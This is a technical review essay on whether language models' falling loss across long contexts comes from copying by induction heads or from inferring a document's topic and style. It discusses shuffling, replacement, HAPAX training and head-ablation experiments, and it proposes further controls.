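The boundary at 50 tokens doesn't appear in larger recent models. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, took a 30-token passage from the middle of each of 449 documents from ten collections of writing and speech in seven languages. Without retraining, Llama 3.1 8B predicted each passage after 0 to 1,024 tokens of earlier text, either intact or shuffled. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern on the collections used for both models.

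Barenholtz measured how much each additional token of intact text improved predictions, then subtracted the improvement that an additional token of shuffled text gave. This benefit of word order fell roughly as one over distance, with no cutoff up to about 1,000 tokens. When measured in nats, it fell slightly faster, with an average exponent of 1.18. At that rate, the order of the text from 100 to 1,000 tokens back improves predictions about two-thirds as much in total as the order from 10 to 100 tokens back.

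The older results may not contradict this. If the benefit is inversely proportional to distance, a token 300 positions back contributes a thirtieth as much as one 10 positions back, which is easy to mistake for no benefit. The newer models are also much larger and may make better use of distant text.

Additional shuffled text gave almost no benefit at long distances. This is weaker evidence against topic inference than it seems, because Barenholtz shuffled the whole context, including the words just before the target. A model that infers the type of document would classify such a context as scrambled words and predict more of them. Shuffling kept the vocabulary but destroyed much of the evidence about style and format.

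A second experiment avoids this problem by shuffling only one distant stretch and leaving everything nearer intact. Order inside the stretch still mattered at every distance, but its benefit fell faster with distance, with an exponent of about 1.3. Barenholtz also reordered whole sentences. Beyond about 100 tokens, this made almost no difference, but scrambling the words inside sentences still mattered. Copying would produce this result because most pairs lie within sentences. The result would also follow if the model needs readable sentences to learn what happened earlier in the document. Barenholtz did not test for copying separately.

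One of the control experiments unexpectedly supports concept inference. When the models read tokens drawn uniformly at random, their perplexity still fell as the context grew, in a pattern similar to that for natural text. Copying can't explain the fall, because random tokens from a large vocabulary rarely repeat, and a repeated pair doesn't help predict what comes next. Barenholtz treats the fall as a matter of the models' calibration. It can also be described as the models gradually inferring that they are reading random tokens and spreading their probability more widely. Random text is an extreme case, however, so the result doesn't show how much the same process contributes in ordinary text.

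Some recent models can also use shuffled text to answer questions. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave reasoning models worked solutions to competition mathematics problems and asked for the answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 90% when the words of the solutions were shuffled, and below 3% when they were replaced with random words. Shuffling tokens instead of words, which splits longer words and numbers, also reduced accuracy to a few percent in the two models with reported figures. Accuracy on such problems is weak evidence about the loss on documents, but the choice of what to shuffle clearly matters. O'Connor and Andreas shuffled whole words, so a name of several tokens stayed intact and an induction head could still complete it.

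### Rare words survive shuffling

The main difficulty in interpreting all these experiments is that shuffled text contains the same words as the original. If "trout" was in the article, it is still there after the shuffle, and a model can reuse it as a cache would. A benefit that survives shuffling could come from inferring that the article is about fishing or just from reusing its words. The mathematics results are ambiguous in the same way, since the answer itself may be among the shuffled words. *Learning from Context*, which tested GPT-2-large on 1,300 texts, also notes that both repetition and topic can still affect predictions after shuffling.

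Deleting earlier occurrences of the target word, as Khandelwal and colleagues did, removes the simplest kind of reuse but leaves related forms, such as a plural or another part of the same name. Sun and colleagues did the same with a transformer of 490 million parameters that read up to 8,192 tokens of a book. The deletions raised the loss on words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens back, so the transformer had been reusing specific words over long distances.

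That transformer seems to have gained very little from repeated words in the distant text once their order was lost. Sun and colleagues shuffled the first 6,000 tokens and, in a separate run, replaced them with text from another book. For words that had appeared only in the distant text, perplexity was 172 after shuffling and 174 after replacement, a difference of about 0.01 nats. But the model still had about 2,000 intact tokens, more than enough to reveal the topic, so the comparison provides little evidence about what happens between tokens 50 and 500.

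### Replacing the text with a similar document

A better control would keep the topic but remove the repetition. Researchers would leave the latest 50 tokens of a document intact and replace the rest of the context with text from another document with the same topic, style and language. The replacement could share common word pairs with the original, such as "of the", but no rare ones.

For comparison, they would also measure the loss with the original text and with an unrelated document. The share of the benefit that comes from the general character of the document would then be

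$$\frac{L_{\text{unrelated}} - L_{\text{matched}}}{L_{\text{unrelated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

If the loss were 3.4 nats after unrelated text, 3.1 after the matched document and 3.0 after the original, the matched document would produce 75% of the original's reduction in loss. This share should be close to 100% under concept inference and close to zero under copying.

The result would depend on how closely the replacement matches the original document. Two articles about river fishing may differ in narrower properties, such as the author's habits or the particular river, and a poor match would make concept inference look less important. If the replacement is allowed to contain a rare word from the original, such as "trout", the model can reuse the word, but banning all shared rare words would leave a strange article about fishing. Running the experiment both ways would give a range of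 estimates. Unrelated text can also mislead the model, so researchers should include a condition with no earlier text.

*On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (Norlund, Doostmohammadi et al., 2023) reports an experiment close to this control, though it was designed to study a different question. The model, RETRO, searches a database for passages similar to the preceding text and uses them to predict the next 64 tokens. Passages from the same document were excluded. The retrieved passages lowered the loss by 11% overall, but almost all of the improvement was on tokens that also appeared in those passages. On the other tokens, the passages raised the loss slightly more than they lowered it.

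*Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) similarly found that the benefit of a retrieved passage correlates much more strongly with the number of tokens it shares with the target text than with similarity of meaning. Both results favor copying, but not decisively, because RETRO also reads the document itself, which may already have revealed the topic. The model may also have predicted some of the shared tokens from the topic instead of copying them.

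As a next step, Norlund and colleagues proposed giving the model text with a similar meaning but different words, which is the essential feature of the control. *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency* (2025) moved in this direction by training separate models with different limits on how many tokens a retrieved passage could share with the text. But the limits applied only during training, and they didn't specifically exclude rare pairs.

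### Joining two documents

Another test would measure the loss after a sudden change of document. Researchers would place 500 tokens of one document directly before the start of another, with no marker between them, and plot the loss against the number of tokens since the join. They would compare this curve with the one for the second document on its own.

Suppose a text switches from English to German after 500 tokens, and each token supplies 0.5 nats of evidence about the language. A Bayesian who assumed the language never changes would need about 500 German tokens to outweigh the English ones. One who allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a change at each token would need only about a dozen. The speed of recovery therefore depends on the probability the model assigns to a change, as well as on how quickly it infers concepts.

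Joining similar documents would be more informative, because the explanations then predict different curves.

| Second document | If concept inference dominates | If copying dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Different topic and style | The loss starts above that of a fresh document, then recovers as the new type becomes clear. | The loss is about the same as for a fresh document and falls as the new text repeats itself. |
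| Same topic and style, no shared rare pairs | The loss stays near its level before the join. | The loss rises to about the level of a fresh document. |

The join itself may make the model's predictions worse, since the second document begins abruptly. Researchers could estimate this effect by cutting a passage out of a single document and joining the text on either side. They could also plot the loss separately for words that have not yet appeared since the join, because copying from the second document can't explain a drop in loss on those words.

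Some of the replacement experiments amount to joining unrelated texts. When Khandelwal and colleagues replaced everything except the latest 50 tokens, the LSTM's loss was still higher than with the original text. Sun and colleagues found that text from another book had no notable effect on their transformer's overall loss if at least 2,000 tokens of the original book followed it. The loss increased as the join moved closer to the target. Both teams chose the replacement text at random, so their results don't show whether a similar document would have raised the loss less than a dissimilar one.

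## Experiments that weaken copying inside the model

A model can still copy the words that remain after text is shuffled or replaced. Researchers can instead leave the text unchanged and weaken the model's ability to copy, during or after training. If the loss falls along a document because of copying, the weakened model should improve much less between tokens 50 and 500 than an unmodified model, but if it falls because of concept inference, the weakened model should improve almost as much.

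### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the Pile from the same random starting point. They trained one normally and left copyable tokens out of the loss for the other, so predicting those tokens well did not lower its loss. They call this method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text.

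In symbols, the rule excludes position $j$ if

$$(x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \quad \text{for some } i < j$$

The training loss is the average over the set $U$ of remaining positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The model still reads the excluded tokens as context. If "Albert Einstein" appears twice, the second "Einstein" doesn't count towards the loss, but the second "Albert" does unless the same word came before it both times.

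The rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens, leaving about 28 billion of the 40 billion used to train the normal model. Less training could have weakened copying, so Şahin and colleagues also trained a control model that excluded randomly chosen tokens. At step 5,000, copying accuracy was 93.7% in the normal model, 93.5% in the control and 13.3% in the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model's copying was therefore weak because of which tokens the rule excluded rather than how many it excluded.

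Training could still reward copying when a pair of tokens nearly repeated an earlier pair. For example, "National" with a space before it and "National" without one are different tokens, but the network represents them with similar lists of numbers (their cosine similarity is 0.84, where 1 means the same direction). In a stricter version, Şahin and colleagues excluded a position if both tokens of the pair had a similarity above 0.3 to those of an earlier pair. This removed 52.5% of the tokens. By the end of training, accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the normal model's under HAPAX and 89% lower under the stricter rule.

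In earlier attempts to suppress induction heads directly, the models kept learning to copy as long as copying lowered the loss. Penalizing the prefix-matching pattern led the model to copy by attending to a neighboring position instead. Resetting every head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3 led a model with 160 million parameters to form three times as many induction heads as usual.

### The jump is confined to copyable tokens

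The normal model's token-loss difference, measured on all tokens, jumped early in training, while the HAPAX model's got worse. In two repeat runs, the normal model's difference peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then stayed near 0.42. Each step used about 2 million tokens, so the peak came after roughly 3.3 billion tokens, within the window that Olsson and colleagues reported for large models. The HAPAX model's difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then fell steadily below zero.

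Şahin and colleagues then measured the difference using only texts in which neither token 50 nor token 500 was copyable.

| Model | All tokens | Uncopyable tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Jumps early in training, then levels off | Rises gradually, with no jump |
| HAPAX | Stays near zero, then turns negative | Rises gradually, to a level not significantly different |

This is the most direct evidence about the phase change. The first row compares two sets of tokens in the same model, so it doesn't depend on anything unusual about HAPAX training. A sudden improvement in recognizing topic or style should have helped with uncopyable tokens too, such as the first "physicist" in a biography of Einstein. The abrupt part of the improvement therefore comes from copying, or from something that helps only where copying would also work. The gradual part doesn't require strong induction heads,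 since a model that copies badly shows about as much gradual improvement.

One complication is that whether a token is copyable depends partly on the token itself. When a model starts to copy, it shifts probability towards tokens that would repeat an earlier pair, which makes all other tokens less likely. If it shifted 5% of its probability this way at token 50 and 20% at token 500, the loss on uncopyable tokens would rise by 0.05 nats at token 50 and by 0.22 nats at token 500. This would lower their token-loss difference by 0.17 nats.

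Such a decline could mask a sudden gain in concept inference, but only if the two had nearly the same size and timing. A cleaner test would use positions where the current token appears for the first time, because an induction head then has no earlier occurrence to match.

### HAPAX teaches the model to avoid repetition

HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also discourages it. Suppose that A has occurred once, followed by B. When A occurs again, the next token counts towards the loss only if it is *not* B. Copying therefore gives the wrong answer at every position that counts, and the model can lower its training loss by making B less likely. For this reason, the negative token-loss difference under HAPAX does not by itself show that copying produces the whole improvement in a normal model.

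HAPAX models became worse at continuing a repeated passage of ordinary text as training went on. In the 1-billion-parameter HAPAX model, six of the ten attention heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token that copying would have predicted.

The validation loss on all tokens of held-out text supports the same conclusion. At step 5,000 it was 3.76 nats for HAPAX and 2.67 for the normal model. If the whole gap of 1.09 nats comes from the 31.7% of tokens that are copyable, the HAPAX model's loss on those tokens was about 3.4 nats higher, so it gave them about a thirtieth of the probability that the normal model did. Losing only the ability to copy could hardly raise the loss that much, because many copyable tokens are easy to predict without copying.

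This extra loss grows along the context because copyable tokens become more common. If their share rose from 15% at token 50 to 30% at token 500, an extra 3.4 nats on each copyable token would lower the token-loss difference by 0.5 nats. That would be enough to make the difference negative even if the HAPAX model inferred concepts as well as the normal one. Subtracting one model's token-loss difference from the other's therefore doesn't give the share of the improvement due to copying.

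HAPAX had lower loss than the normal model on uncopyable tokens at both positions. Şahin and colleagues interpret this as better use of context, but some of the advantage probably comes simply from HAPAX avoiding repetition. A normal model has to assign some probability to tokens that would repeat a pair, which is always wasted on uncopyable tokens, while a HAPAX model can spread that probability over the other tokens. The comparison of the two models on uncopyable tokens is therefore less reliable than the absence of a jump in the normal model.

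### What else could help with uncopyable tokens

The gradual improvement on uncopyable tokens is what concept inference would produce, but several other processes could produce it too.

The HAPAX rule concerns pairs of words, so "trout" counts as uncopyable in "a trout" if it has appeared only in "the trout". Reusing single words from a cache of recent ones would still help to predict it. Olsson and colleagues mention basic copying heads as the only likely source of in-context learning besides induction heads in two-layer attention-only models, although they expect induction heads to be more powerful.

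A model could also keep track of particular people and facts, and use them to make predictions that don't depend on a general property of the document. If a story says that Anna gave a letter to Ben, "Ben" becomes more likely when someone asks who has the letter. If an article says that a company opened in 1950 and closed in 2000, the model can predict "fifty" in a later sentence about how many years it lasted.

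A third possibility is looser matching. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens and handle tasks such as translating a word. They call these concept-level induction heads, where "concept" refers to the meaning of a word, not a latent concept behind a document. Models need ordinary induction heads to copy nonsense exactly. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the ordinary heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. A paraphrase can contain many uncopyable tokens even though all its content comes from one earlier passage.

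HAPAX doesn't remove this kind of matching. Şahin and colleagues found concept-level heads of similar strength in the normal and HAPAX models. Their average accuracy in translating words from eight languages into English was 4.3% for the normal model, 6.1% for HAPAX and 7.9% for the stricter version. Even the stricter rule usually leaves translated pairs in the loss, because the similarity between words in different languages tends to fall below its threshold. Looser matching could therefore explain part of what remains under HAPAX, and no measurement has yet separated its effect from that of concept inference.

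### How far the HAPAX results reach

The main runs used one random seed and ended at step 19,900. They followed the Pythia training recipe, which runs for 143,000 steps, so the results cover only the first seventh of a full run. Şahin and colleagues later trained models from two more seeds for 18,000 steps, on different hardware and at a different numerical precision. The token-loss difference again jumped in the normal models and fell below zero under HAPAX. A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters and trained for 25,000 steps, also showed a gradual rise on uncopyable tokens. The pattern is therefore not specific to one run, but improvements that develop late in training could still change it.

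HAPAX also leaves some induction-like attention in place. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores averaged 0.40, compared with 0.61 in the normal model, and one head still scored close to 1.

Part of this pattern seems to come from previous-token heads, which may be useful for other purposes, such as assembling words from fragments. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing such heads from step 5,000 of the normal model and inserted it into an untrained copy of that model. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, even though the later heads still had random parameters. Training that doesn't reward copying can therefore still produce heads that attend to the token they would need to copy, though in the HAPAX model many of these heads make that token less likely.

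### Changing when models learn to copy

Researchers can also make the model learn to copy earlier or later in training, instead of discouraging copying throughout. If copying causes the jump in the token-loss difference, the jump should shift in the same direction.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, controlled the formation of induction heads in a language model with 3 million parameters by giving some training tokens more weight than others. They used a measure called susceptibility, which is based on how much a head's parameters could vary without raising the loss much. A head's susceptibility to a token in a given context is how this freedom would change if the token became slightly more common in that context. They separated a table of susceptibilities for many heads and tokens into patterns, one of which linked repeated sequences in the text to the heads of the induction circuit.

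Wang and Murfet then retrained the model with different weights on the tokens in that pattern. More weight on the tokens that engage the circuit made it form sooner, and less weight delayed or prevented it. This supports the finding by Aoyama and colleagues that repetition in the training text controls whether induction heads form.

The effect of the extra weight also depends on its timing. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), extra weight on tokens in repeated patterns sped up the formation of induction heads if it came while the model was starting to learn them, but delayed or disrupted them if it came earlier. Changing how much some tokens count therefore does not simply strengthen or weaken one mechanism, which is another reason for caution about HAPAX.

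Copying accuracy can also rise suddenly during training. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) compares this rise to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to perform well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data. With dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, the rise came at 10 billion tokens instead of 15 billion. A higher learning rate also made it come sooner.

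Both figures are later than the phase change at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Copying could still have caused the phase change, because the timing of the jump in accuracy did not depend on the number of tokens. Copying can also lower the loss before it is accurate enough to succeed in a test.

With these methods, researchers could test the role of copying without teaching the model never to repeat itself. They could train several models in which induction heads form at different times, then plot the token-loss difference separately for copyable and uncopyable tokens. If copying causes only the abrupt part of the rise, the jump on copyable tokens should occur when the induction heads form, while the gradual rise on uncopyable tokens should occur at about the same time in every model.

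Copying can also be moved to a separate component. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with an extra head dedicated to copying. In versions with 1.7 billion parameters, the rest of the network contained 4 induction heads when tested on sequences of length 128, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The extra head thus did copying that ordinary models spread across many heads. Switching it off after training and plotting the loss by position could show how much the rest of the network's predictions improve later in the text. The rest of the network would probably predict copyable tokens badly, because the extra head handled them during training, so the uncopyable tokens would again be more informative.

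### Effects of removing heads on loss by position

Ablation after training does not change the learned parameters, so it avoids the side effects of HAPAX. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference, but the evidence for larger models is less clear.

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of the attention heads in each model and measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts from the Pile. Removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. This supports copying as one source of the improvement but does not show that it is the main one.

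Function-vector heads are relevant to concept inference because they encode the task a prompt demonstrates, which the prompt often doesn't state. If the same heads encoded a document's topic or style, removing them should flatten the position curve. Removing them has a smaller effect on the token-loss difference, which is evidence that they don't encode topic or style, but the method used to find them weakens this evidence.

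To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt took few-shot prompts and shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. The head's function-vector score was the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer. A head that tracks genre or an author's habits may not score well, so other heads could still carry out concept inference.

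The size of the induction-head effect is also hard to interpret. Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads intact, so any induction heads among them kept working. They replaced the outputs of the heads they ablated with averages from few-shot tasks, which may be unsuitable for ordinary text. Because of these choices, the results are better suited to comparing the two types of head than to estimating how much of the total improvement either type causes.

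Damage to early predictions can also raise the token-loss difference. Kapl and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the harm at every position, and they found that removing induction heads did more harm at later positions. But they didn't separate copyable from uncopyable tokens, so some of that harm could come from losing the looser matching that the same heads do.

Removing some induction heads may also leave others that do the same thing. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that when some heads in a model with 160 million parameters became weaker at induction, others became stronger. In a model with 14 million parameters, the heads mostly became stronger or weaker together. Any attempt to disable copying in a large model therefore needs a check that the model has stopped copying.

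### Effects on few-shot accuracy

Experiments on few-shot prompts give different results, and partly contradict one another. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, each model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they alternated between two letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. The prompt included ten labeled examples, and guessing would be 50% accurate.

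Crosbie and Shutova removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. In a separate test, called attention knockout, they kept these heads but blocked the attention pattern typical of induction. In this task, the block stopped labels, colons and line breaks from attending to whatever followed earlier tokens of the same kind. For example, the colon before the missing label could no longer attend to the labels after earlier colons.

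| Change to the model | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B | Accuracy, InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Remove 1% of heads at random | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Remove the top 1% of induction heads | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Block the induction pattern in the top 1% | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| Remove 3% of heads at random | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Remove the top 3% of induction heads | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Block the induction pattern in the top 3% | 58.7% | 61.2% |

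The random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads, so the difference isn't due to some layers being more important than others. Blocking the pattern did almost as much damage as removing the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it did more. The way these heads attend to earlier labels therefore seems to matter for the task.

These results seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that removing induction heads has only a small effect on few-shot accuracy in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier ablation studies, including Crosbie and Shutova's, had also removed heads that act as function-vector heads. When they removed induction heads without sparing such heads, accuracy fell in their own models too. Attention knockout doesn't fully answer this objection, because a head that infers the task from the earlier labels would also fail if it couldn't attend to them.

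In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which later declined. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, or that some heads do both and do less induction over time. HAPAX is some evidence against a strong version of the stepping-stone idea, because function-vector heads formed even though copying was weak.

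The effect also depends on the type of task. In Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks, the correct label appears among the examples, so a model can answer by copying it. Şahin and colleagues found that HAPAX did much worse than the normal model on tasks that can be solved this way, but about as well on tasks that usually need a new answer. When the task was to pick the first of three listed words, accuracy was 94.9% for the normal model and 19.1% for HAPAX. Over 34 tasks that usually need a new answer, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word, the averages were 20.6% and 19.5%.

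Copying helps even on some of those 34 tasks. One asks which instrument a musician plays and has only four possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples. The normal model scored 23.9% on this task, but 0% when the examples never included the right answer. Under the same restriction, the normal model averaged 15.1% across all 34 tasks and HAPAX averaged 22.1%. As with uncopyable tokens, this comparison favors a model that avoids repetition, because repeating an answer from the examples is always wrong.

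HAPAX is another case in which accuracy and loss diverged, since the token-loss difference fell below zero while average accuracy on the 34 tasks barely changed. Crosbie and Shutova also point out that disabling a mechanism can show that it matters, but not that it is the only mechanism that matters.

### A proposal: disable copying, fix the concept, or do both

A more decisive experiment, proposed here, would combine ablation with the method described earlier for fixing a model's estimate of the latent concept. Researchers would run the same trained model on the same documents under four conditions: unaltered, with induction heads disabled, with the inferred concept fixed from the first token, and with both changes. For each condition, they would plot position curves for copyable and uncopyable tokens.

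The table shows what each explanation predicts between tokens 50 and 500 if it accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

| Condition | Copying: copyable tokens | Copying: uncopyable tokens | Concept inference: copyable tokens | Concept inference: uncopyable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Loss falls | Nearly flat | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Induction heads disabled | Nearly flat | Nearly flat | Loss falls | Loss falls |
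| Concept fixed | Loss falls | Nearly flat | Nearly flat | Nearly flat |
| Both | Nearly flat | Nearly flat | Nearly flat | Nearly flat |

The HAPAX results make it unlikely that either exact copying or concept inference explains the whole improvement. Predictions also improve on uncopyable tokens, which exact copying can't explain, and concept inference doesn't explain why the jump is confined to copyable ones. It is more likely that copying produces most of the fall in loss on copyable tokens and something else produces the fall on the rest. The condition with the concept fixed would show whether the other cause is concept inference. If the loss on uncopyable tokens still fell with copying weakened and the concept fixed, the likely causes would be reused single words, remembered facts or looser matching. Separately plotting the loss on words that have not yet appeared in the document would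 rule out the reuse of single words.

Running both changes together would also show whether the two processes depend on each other. Suppose the token-loss difference on all tokens had these values, which are invented.

| | Concept free to update | Concept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads working | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Induction heads disabled | 0.15 | 0.12 |

If fixing the concept lowered the difference by 0.10 nats when the induction heads worked but by only 0.03 when they were disabled, most of the benefit of inference would come from helping the model choose what to copy, as in the sequences that Saanum and colleagues studied. If fixing the concept instead lowered the difference more when the heads were disabled, inference and copying would be partial substitutes, and inference would help predict some tokens that copying normally handles.

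Attention knockout would be a better way to disable copying than removing whole heads, since it leaves the heads' other functions intact. At every position, researchers would block attention to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. They would do this in all heads, so that copying could not shift to other heads, and check that copying accuracy on repeated random tokens had fallen sharply. As a control, they would block attention to the same number of randomly chosen earlier positions.

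Researchers should also report the loss at each position, not just the token-loss difference. Disabling copying should flatten the curve by raising the loss at later positions. If fixing the concept flattened the curve in the same way, the intervention would have damaged the model, and the flatter curve would not be evidence for concept inference.
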